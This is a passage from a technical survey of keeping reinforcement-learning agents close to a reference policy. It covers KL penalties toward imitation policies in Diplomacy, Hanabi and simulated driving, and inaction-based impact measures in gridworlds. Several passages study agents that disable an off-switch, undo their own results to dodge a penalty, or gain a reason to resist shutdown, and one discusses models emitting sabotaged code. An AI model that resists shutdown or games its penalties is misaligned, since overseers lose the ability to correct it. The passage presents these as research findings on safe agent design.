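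The chance of a harmful answer is then at most the number of rounds times the average chance for the safest models. Suppose two of three models write sabotaged code once in a million answers and the third always does. With ten rounds, the algorithm's chance of outputting sabotaged code is at most one in 100,000. If the designer assumes only one model is safe, the algorithm uses just the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does. A single bad model can make it decline every time.

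Unlike the pessimistic imitator, this method needs only samples and probabilities, which many language models can supply. But even benign models may give very different probabilities to the same answer, and the method then often declines to respond. Kalai and colleagues leave this problem mostly to future work.

### What this implies for a success threshold

Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem about policies with nearly the highest possible utility. They do not prove the claims made here about an agent with a success threshold, which are inferences from their proof.

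Let utility be 1 for success and 0 for failure. After an unprecedented event, the ideal imitator gives a near-optimal policy's actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the policy itself gives them. If that policy nearly always succeeds, the base success rate s is at least about 2^−Δ, even if the person would never succeed. The agent can therefore reach the threshold at a finite KL, and the closest policy does so by copying the imitator's behaviour conditional on success. This behaviour includes things the person might do and simple strategies to which the imitator still gives some probability. The agent will mostly use whichever successful behaviour is most probable under the imitator.

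Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in a million to a simple strategy that always succeeds but that no person would use. The table shows how often the agent's successes would come from this strategy.

| Success rate of the person's own methods | Share of successes from the inhuman strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

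The table omits the threshold p because p affects how often the agent succeeds but not the way it succeeds. Halving p halves the rate at which the agent uses the inhuman strategy but leaves the shares unchanged. The guarantee that no behaviour becomes more than p/s times as likely still holds, but the bound is relative to the imitator's rate of harm, which can be far higher than the person's. A quantilizer that samples from an imitation policy has the same problem.

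Success conditioning on recorded episodes, which Russo analysed, is safer in this respect because every recorded success is something the person did. The risk arises when a network generalizes from those records to situations they don't cover.

A threshold removes an agent's incentive to save its KL budget for an unprecedented event. An agent that maximizes utility within the budget has this incentive because more utility is always better, but an agent with a threshold copies the imitator if the imitator already succeeds often enough. The danger is greatest for tasks at which people almost never succeed.

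With a pessimistic imitator as the reference, the inhuman strategy would have probability zero. But if the person can't do the task, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference can meet the threshold without help, and the designer must decide how to count episodes in which the agent asks for it. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving those episodes zero utility, to encourage the agent to act when it can. Under that rule, the agent could not meet a threshold of 0.9. If asking counted as success, it could meet the same threshold by asking for help in nine episodes out of ten.

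## Agents held close to human play and human driving

An agent that works among people has another reason to stay close to human behavior. Drivers and teammates rely on one another's habits, so an agent that ignores those habits can fail even when its plan is excellent. Researchers have tested this in games and simulated traffic, using a policy trained to imitate people as the reference. Their agents pursue high scores rather than a success threshold, so most of the results concern the weighted form.

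### Why practising alone isn't enough

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold when the game involves cooperation, because there may be many equally good conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that develop a language through self-play will almost certainly not arrive at English.

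In a simpler case from traffic, two cars meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Agents trained from scratch by self-play can learn either convention. An agent that learned to keep left would pass copies of itself safely but collide with people who keep right.

A KL penalty towards human behaviour can lead agents to keep to the same side of the road as people. Suppose people keep right 99 percent of the time. With a penalty weight β of 0.2, an agent surrounded by cars on the left would still keep right 40 percent of the time, which is enough to bring the whole group back to the right. With β = 0.1, keeping left sustains itself once everyone does it, so the penalty helps only if training starts close enough to human behaviour.

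### Search anchored to an imitation policy

The board game Diplomacy is a common test because it mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's move, and few players win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

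Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a search method for this game called piKL. It chooses each move as follows:

1. Draw up to 30 likely actions for every player from an imitation policy trained on human games.
2. Let all the players choose among these actions over 512 rounds. In each round, a player weighs each action's average value against the others' choices so far, using a network that estimates how good the resulting position is.
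3. Play according to the agent's average policy over the rounds.

As the rounds go on, the policy in step 2 approaches

π(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

where π0 is the imitation policy, Q(a) is the average value of action a, and β is the penalty weight, which these papers write as λ. This is the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty in language model training. The difference is that Q(a) depends on the other players, who are choosing by the same formula.

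Suppose the imitation policy supports a neighbour 90 percent of the time and attacks 10 percent of the time, and attacking adds 0.02 to the expected final score, which runs from 0 to 1. The agent attacks 12 percent of the time with β = 0.1, 45 percent with β = 0.01, and almost always with β = 0.001. If the two actions had the same expected score, it would attack 10 percent of the time for any β. With a small β, the agent therefore stays close to human play when moves are nearly equal in value, and otherwise almost always picks the better move.

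The table shows one agent's average score against six copies of the imitation policy. A seventh copy would average 14.3 percent.

| Penalty weight β | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

With β = 0.1, the agent predicted moves in 226 held-out human games about as well as the imitation policy and played better. With β = 0.001, it played better than unpenalized search and predicted human moves more accurately. piKL probably scored higher because it models the other players as humanlike, which they were in this test. DORA, a program trained by self-play from scratch, predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders.

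In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, two copies of an imitation policy averaged 8.8 points, while the people in its training data averaged 15.9. Part of this gap comes from drawing actions at random, since the policy scored 19.7 when it always took its most likely action. Two piKL agents with β = 10 averaged 15.2 points and predicted human moves at least as accurately as the imitation policy. (The weights are larger here because the values run into the tens.) Search without a penalty scored 20.2, but its accuracy at predicting human moves fell from 64 to 25 percent.

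Moving away from an imitation policy can bring an agent closer to the people it imitates. This also happened in chess, where a search anchored to an imitation policy raised accuracy at predicting strong amateurs' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent while winning 88 percent of games against that policy. The improvement was larger for stronger players and slower games, which suggests that the imitation policy had missed some of the planning people do.

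### Playing Diplomacy with people

Bakhtin and colleagues turned piKL into a training method. Their agent, Diplodocus, trains by self-play, using a search anchored to a fixed imitation policy. During the search, each player's β varies from round to round, so some simulated players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue value. Except on the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its actual move with a very small β of 0.0001, so it plans for human-like partners but can itself depart further from human play.

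They tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The last column ranks the 43 participants with at least five games by Elo, a rating that corrects for opponents' strength and, here, for the starting country.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score over 50 games | Rank |
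|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored self-play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored self-play, with a weaker anchor for some players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are standard errors, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people or even BRBot. The person ranked second averaged 25 percent over 13 games. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, and DORA plays a two-player version of Diplomacy at a superhuman level, so weak tactics alone probably don't explain the gap.

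An agent that started self-play from an imitation policy, but had no continuing penalty for departing from it, still drifted away from human play. It averaged 15 percent against a varied group of other programs, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 percent. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) likewise keeps the anchor policy fixed when training Hanabi agents, to stop them drifting from human conventions.

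Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent had played. One noted that DORA kept expecting a neighbour not to attack and did not allow for vindictiveness. The same expert thought that BRBot, which tended to signal friendship to every neighbour at once, might as well have signalled nothing. All three preferred one of the Diplodocus agents as an ally, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Each expert reviewed only seven games per agent, so their opinions are useful mainly as descriptions of style.

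Meta's Cicero used anchored search in the full game of Diplomacy, where players negotiate by message. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. Because Cicero combined the search with a language model that negotiated, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor.

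### Driving among recorded drivers

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea to simulated traffic scenes rebuilt from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each simulated car has eight seconds to reach the place where the recorded car ended up. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing for keeping its distance or obeying road rules, because Cornelisse and Vinitsky wanted those habits to come from imitation.

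Their imitation policy learned from just 30 minutes of driving. The agents then trained by self-play on 200 scenes with the loss

(1 − β) × reinforcement learning loss + β × KL(π0‖π)

where β is 0.06. The table compares them with agents trained without the penalty, on 10,000 new scenes. The other cars were either copies of the agent or replays of the human drivers' recorded paths.

| Agent | Other cars | Reached the goal | Left the road | Collided |
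|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | Copies | 49.2% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Self-play, no penalty | Copies | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Self-play, penalty | Copies | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Imitation policy | Recorded drivers | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | Recorded drivers | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play, penalty | Recorded drivers | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty made little difference when agents drove among copies of themselves, but it nearly halved the collision rate when they drove among recorded human drivers, as one would expect if the unpenalized agents had learned conventions of their own. The difference was greatest where paths crossed. In the training scenes, 40 to 65 percent of unpenalized cars collided if their path crossed at least one other car's, while the penalized agents' collision rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of their rate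 among copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and found that the penalized agents left more room between cars.

The figures in the abstract are better than those in the table: 93 percent of cars reached the goal, 3.5 percent left the road and 3 percent collided. They come from the training scenes, with copies of the agent driving all the other cars. On the same scenes, the penalty reduced the average distance from the human driver's path by about 60 percent and the average error in speed by 64 percent, while the share of cars that reached their goals stayed almost the same.

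Recorded drivers are only a stand-in for people, because they can't brake or swerve when an agent does something unexpected. On the new scenes, agents trained among recorded drivers with the same penalty collided less often (11.4 percent) but also arrived less often (72.7 percent) than agents trained by self-play.

The self-play agents also fail differently from the imitation policy. In tests among recorded drivers, about 40 percent of the imitation policy's failures are cars that don't arrive in time. Nearly all the self-play agents' failures are crashes or departures from the road, with or without the penalty. The reward is zero for every kind of failure, so only the penalty could keep the agents' failures harmless, and at this weight it didn't.

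### What the other direction of KL changes

piKL penalizes KL(π‖π0), while Cornelisse and Vinitsky penalize KL(π0‖π). Their penalty, like the limits on rare actions described earlier, mainly discourages the agent from abandoning what the reference policy does. Suppose only one manoeuvre reaches the goal and the imitation policy never performs it. A penalty on KL(π‖π0) rules out the manoeuvre, however small its weight. With a penalty on KL(π0‖π) and β = 0.06, the best policy performs it 94 percent of the time.

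The same applies to a bounded goal. Even if the reference never succeeds, an agent with a success threshold of 0.9 can come as close to it as ln 10, or 2.3 nats, in KL(π0‖π). The contrast is less sharp in practice because real networks give every action some probability. The choice makes sense for agents meant to share the road with people, because other drivers rely on ordinary habits.

The choice of KL direction can also have a practical reason. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) want agents to respect constraints that an expert obeys but never states. They maximize reward while limiting KL(expert‖agent), which they can estimate from recordings by checking how much probability the agent gives to the expert's actions. Estimating KL(agent‖expert) would require the expert's probabilities for the agent's actions, which recordings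 don't contain. They note that using KL(expert‖agent) also leads the agent to learn the different behaviors the expert demonstrates.

An estimate from recordings covers only the situations the expert reached, so constraints that matter only in other situations don't affect it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky avoid this limit by training an imitation policy, which they can compare with the agent in any situation the agent reaches. But an imitation policy's predictions may be badly wrong in situations unlike its training data.

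### References that are too confident

In new situations, an imitation policy can allow too wide a range of actions, as Cohen and colleagues feared, but it can also be far too confident in a narrow range. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this overconfidence in robot control, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces on joints. The imitation policy usually predicts a normal distribution for each number, with a mean μ0 and a standard deviation σ0. Training fits both to the demonstrations, but nothing in it makes σ0 grow where there are no demonstrations, and Rudner and colleagues found that σ0 shrank towards zero there.

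If the agent's own distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

KL(π‖π0) = ln (σ0/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ0)²] / (2σ0²) − 1/2

Suppose the agent's mean differs from the reference's by 0.5 and σ is 0.1. The KL is 12.5 nats if σ0 is also 0.1, but about 1,297 nats if σ0 is 0.01. The force pulling the agent's mean towards the reference's is proportional to 1/σ0², so it rises a hundredfold. Training then becomes unstable, or the penalty pulls the agent towards actions that no expert recommended, because μ0 is mostly a guess far from the demonstrations.

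The other direction, KL(π0‖π), is much less sensitive. It rises only from 12.5 to 14.3 nats in the same example, though it would still pull the agent towards a bad guess.

To confirm the cause, Rudner and colleagues changed only the variance of a reference policy whose mean actions achieved 60 percent of the best possible performance. As the variance fell, the KL divergence and the training gradients exploded, and the agent's performance collapsed. Variances smaller than those they report caused numerical overflow.

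Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards the reference policy's bad guesses. To reduce this pull, the reference policy has to become less certain in situations further from the demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts directly from the recorded examples. It predicts the expert's action with little uncertainty near a recorded situation. Further away, its uncertainty increases and the penalty weakens.

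They tested it on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. The agent reached a stable success rate of 90 percent within 100,000 steps, while the best earlier method needed four times as many. In another test, they gave every reference the same means and varied only the method of estimating uncertainty. The means alone succeeded about 80 percent of the time. With the Gaussian process, the trained agent succeeded nearly always. With two common neural network estimates of uncertainty, one of which combines several networks, it never exceeded 20 percent. These references already had a minimum variance, so the test also shows that setting a minimum isn't enough.

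Small datasets add a moderate amount of training time. On a simulated running task, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds with 15,000. The agent learned just as well from one demonstration as from fifteen.

With this remedy, the reference constrains the agent least where nobody knows what the expert would do. That is helpful in a simulator, where a failed attempt does no harm. In a setting with irreversible mistakes, the pessimistic imitator instead asks for help when it doesn't know what the expert would do.

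### Human errors and human limits

A penalty for departing from human behaviour preserves mistakes along with conventions. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recorded drivers' actions, the cars left the road more than 12 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had to infer the steering and acceleration from noisy data. The trained agents ignored most, but not all, of these bad actions. In most comparisons, self-play agents trained with the penalty left the road slightly more often than those trained without it, and the rate rose with the penalty weight.

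Staying close to human play can also preserve the limits of human skill. In Diplomacy, an agent penalized heavily enough to stay as human-like as the imitation policy scored less than half as much as it did with a weaker penalty. Imitation policies are often weaker than the people they copy, which lowers the limit further. Jacob and colleagues report that one trained on chess players of a certain rating falls hundreds of rating points short of them in most games. Their Diplomacy search can find a brilliant move only if it is among the 30 or so candidates that the imitation policy supplies.

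Diplodocus escapes these limits to some extent, because its candidate moves come from its own training and it plays with a tiny penalty weight (β = 0.0001). One expert saw it make stronger moves than a person would. But at that weight, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score multiplies a move's odds over an alternative by about 22,000. Human habit then affects only the choice between moves of almost equal value, so it would do little to stop the agent from taking a harmful action that scored slightly better.

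Reward can correct a human error only if the error lowers the reward. The simulated cars lose their reward when they leave the road, so training removes much of that behaviour. Speeding and following too closely lower the reward only when they lead to a crash, so training does little to remove these habits from an agent anchored to drivers who have them.

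## Distance from doing nothing in gridworld experiments

An agent kept close to human behaviour also copies human faults. Doing nothing looks like a safer reference policy because an idle agent breaks nothing, and it doesn't require anyone to record demonstrations. Researchers have tested this reference mostly in gridworlds, using several measures of how far an agent departs from inaction.

### Counting commands

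The crudest measure is the number of commands the agent issues. The parcel robot needs ten commands to take the path and six to cross the flower bed. With a success threshold of 0.9, it averages 9 commands per episode if it uses only the path and 5.4 if it uses only the bed. To minimize the count, the robot crosses the bed in 90 percent of episodes, while the closest policy in KL crosses it in 9 percent. Because the count is linear, the robot makes every delivery by the route that takes fewer commands, however small the difference.

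An agent that issues few commands can still have large effects. One command can delete a database, and careful routes are often longer than careless ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a gridworld in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. The agent received 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move, which amounts to a penalty on commands, and it still pushed the box into the corner.

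The count also depends on how the designer divides behaviour into commands. If the parcel robot had a single command for following the whole path, it would never cross the flower bed.

### Three baselines

Other measures compare the state of the world with a baseline, usually the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. One reason to penalize change, given in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), is that our surroundings already suit us fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel describe the aim as getting an agent to do its task and "do nothing else", and say low impact is hard to formalize.

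At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β d(s₊; b)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s₊ is the state that follows, b is the baseline state, d is a measure of the difference between them, and β is the penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
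- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had replaced only its latest action with a no-op.

Two conveyor belt environments show how much the choice of baseline matters. On the first belt, a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. If the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as a change, so the agent knocks the dish off before the person can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Under either inaction baseline, the person is expected to eat the sushi, so the agent leaves it alone.

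The second belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so keeping it intact counts as a departure. Suppose the vase would have broken on step 5 of a 20-step episode, and the agent loses 1 for each step from then on that the vase is intact. An agent that takes the vase off and leaves it safe scores 50 − 16 = 34. An agent that collects the reward and then puts the vase back, so that it breaks on step 8, scores 50 − 3 = 47. Undoing its own success in this way is called offsetting.

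In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced stepwise inaction to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. From then on, the baseline also contains the rescued vase, so there is no penalty for leaving it alone.

### Relative reachability

The designer must choose the distance measure d as well as the baseline. One option is unreachability, which measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette would receive no additional penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

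Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s, and equals γ^n, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps in the fastest route. When γ is 1, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't.

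Suppose the parcel robot's world has four states, because the parcel is either delivered or not and the flowers are either intact or crushed, and the robot can't undo either change. If it waits, all four states remain reachable. Delivering by the path leaves two reachable, a distance of 1/2, and delivering across the bed leaves one, a distance of 3/4. At a success threshold of 0.9, the expected distance is 0.45 by the path and 0.675 across the bed, so the robot takes the path whenever it delivers. This spares the flowers completely, which minimizing KL didn't do. But if the designer leaves flowers out of the description of the world, both routes have the same distance, and minimizing it no longer protects the flowers.

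Relative reachability distinguishes large effects from small ones, but the penalty added by each further effect shrinks quickly. In a room full of vases, breaking the first rules out half of all arrangements of broken and unbroken vases. Breaking the second rules out another quarter, and breaking the tenth only about a thousandth. An agent whose task requires breaking several vases therefore has little reason to spare the next one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but someone would have to choose or learn the weights.

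The table shows whether agents avoided the bad behaviour in three tests: taking the sushi, putting the vase back, and pushing the box into the corner. It covers the versions with discounting. Attainable utility, the third measure, compares how well the agent could pursue various goals from the two states. Here it counts both gains and losses.

| Test | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
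|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | yes | yes | yes |
| Sushi | Relative reachability | no | yes | yes |
| Sushi | Attainable utility | no | yes | yes |
| Vase | Unreachability | yes | no | yes |
| Vase | Relative reachability | yes | no | yes |
| Vase | Attainable utility | yes | no | yes |
| Box | Unreachability | no | no | no |
| Box | Relative reachability | yes | yes | yes |
| Box | Attainable utility | yes | yes | yes |

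Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the moving belt prevents the agent from ever restoring the starting state, so the agent gets the maximum penalty whatever it does. Without discounting, relative reachability also passes the vase test under the inaction baseline if it counts only losses of reachability. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

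Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and test, using a score for safe behaviour that the agent couldn't see. The table therefore shows how each design performs with a well-chosen weight, though a designer who had such a score would have little need for the penalty.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is impractical outside small worlds. Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues developed, needs only a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a in state s. Then

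Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

and the agent maximizes its task reward minus β × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op). (The paper writes λ for β.) The scale makes the penalty independent of the units in which the auxiliary goals pay out.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues created each one by assigning a random reward to every state, on the theory that breaking a vase makes any goal that involves vases harder to achieve. They normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough to stop the agent from trapping a crate in a corner.

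They tested the method on five small tasks:

- **Options:** reach a goal without trapping a crate in a corner.
- **Damage:** reach a goal without bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** let the system shut down, instead of disabling the off-switch to reach the goal.
- **Offset:** rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and leave it rescued.
- **Interference:** reach a goal without blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

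| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| – with the starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| – with the inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
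| – counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| – learned without a world model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used a stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains, so the table mostly compares these design choices.

The off-switch shows why the penalty covers gains as well as losses. If the agent does nothing, the system shuts down and the agent can't pursue any goal. Disabling the switch preserves the agent's options, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two penalties in their off-switch test with the inaction baseline, but they warn that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements.

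The Correction test also requires looking ahead. The system shuts down unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If disabling the switch now is compared with a single no-op, the penalty is only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch a step later. The full method instead simulates several more steps of doing nothing, so the system shuts down in the baseline and the penalty is 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. The version without a world model can't run this simulation, so it disables the switch.

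### SafeLife

These tasks have at most dozens of states. SafeLife is a much larger test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, called for more research before impact measures are applied to large, changing worlds like this one.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation there. The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which did not affect the task reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a network that compressed what the agent saw into one number. The table compares the result with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained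 without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

They also tested a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. In the two middle tasks, it prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation but reduced the agent's reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. A starting-state baseline works best when only the agent changes the environment, as the sushi test had suggested.

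The evidence has some weaknesses. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In a second set of runs on the first task, side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28 percent in the first set. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised the researchers and remains unexplained. The researchers also caution that the auxiliary goals may miss effects far from the agent.

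*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, not other people's. A robot with a key could lock everyone else out of a room with almost no penalty, because it could still get in.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving.

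The problem that arises depends on how the penalty measures distance. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent is not penalized for steering safely, but it is also not penalized for damage that a crash would have caused anyway, such as spilling coffee in the car.

Penalizing gains is worse. Suppose an agent will crash if it does nothing, and after the crash it could achieve only 1 percent of what it could have achieved on its auxiliary goals by steering. In the formula for attainable utility preservation, Penalty/Scale is then 0.99/0.01 = 99 for steering and 0 for crashing. The penalty on gains makes an agent accept shutdown, but it also discourages the agent from preventing an accident. Either event would end the agent's options if it did nothing, so avoiding either one counts as a gain.

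Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, defend inaction as a baseline on other grounds. They intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, which may be bad, and they don't count bad outcomes as side effects if the agent didn't cause them. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy. The first view suits a bystander, such as a robot walking past the sushi belt. The second fits better when the agent has been put in control of something, such as a car, because it is then responsible for harm that results from doing nothing.

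*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) measures an AI's impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on. This baseline can keep a low-impact AI from preventing harms it did not cause. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, deflecting it would produce a world very different from the baseline, so the AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it.

Their remedy uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each calculate one of the laser's two coordinates. Each AI's goal covers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so each can output the correct coordinate and still have a low impact. With both running, the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either can detect that the other is running, so it works only for tasks that an AI can do without observing its surroundings.

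Other remedies replace inaction with a better policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as the baseline for a car, but found it hard to define such defaults without reference to the task. An expert could write a safe policy by hand, though Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and isn't always feasible. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm relative to any reference policy the designer supplies, then searches for a policy that does less harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. All of these remedies require finding a policy worth trusting, a problem that inaction seemed to avoid.

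*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative changes, and gives the agent a separate motive to help others. This could lead the agent to prevent harms that inaction allows, if it correctly judges who needs help.

### Delayed effects and useful undoing

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes its fall. The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once after the agent's action and once after a no-op, with the agent doing nothing afterward in both simulations.

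That repair is incomplete. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The simulation predicts the broken vase as soon as the door opens, so the agent receives the penalty then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it. If the penalty also counts gains, the agent receives a further penalty for saving the vase.

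Lindner and colleagues add that simulating an idle agent makes some safe actions look dangerous. For example, a robot that has just jumped would never prepare to land in the simulation. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. That could reopen the loophole in the off-switch test, because an agent that planned to disable the switch a step later would lose little by waiting.

The inaction baseline rightly gives the agent a reason to close the door, since the vase would survive if the agent never left the house. But it also encourages the agent to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which was only a means to its goal, but not the effects of the rescue, which was meant to keep the vase intact. Krakovna and colleagues suggest handling this distinction in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every moment the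 vase remains safe.

Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. They propose using a causal model to protect the effects of reaching the goal, while letting the agent undo everything else. This also requires a definite goal state.

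As another way to reward caution, the 2020 paper proposes a bonus for remaining able to do a random future task in the same environment. If the agent would need n steps to complete that task and an agent that had done nothing would need m, the bonus is proportional to γ^max(n, m). The agent therefore gains nothing from keeping a task possible that inaction would have made impossible, or from making a task quicker than it would be after inaction. In a deterministic world, the bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it never rewards interference.

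The table shows the average number of bad acts per episode. In the last two tests, the agent collects coins among two or three boxes that it can push into positions from which they can't be moved.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase on the route | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
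| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three, but its agent still spoiled about one box per episode.

### Harmless changes and chance events

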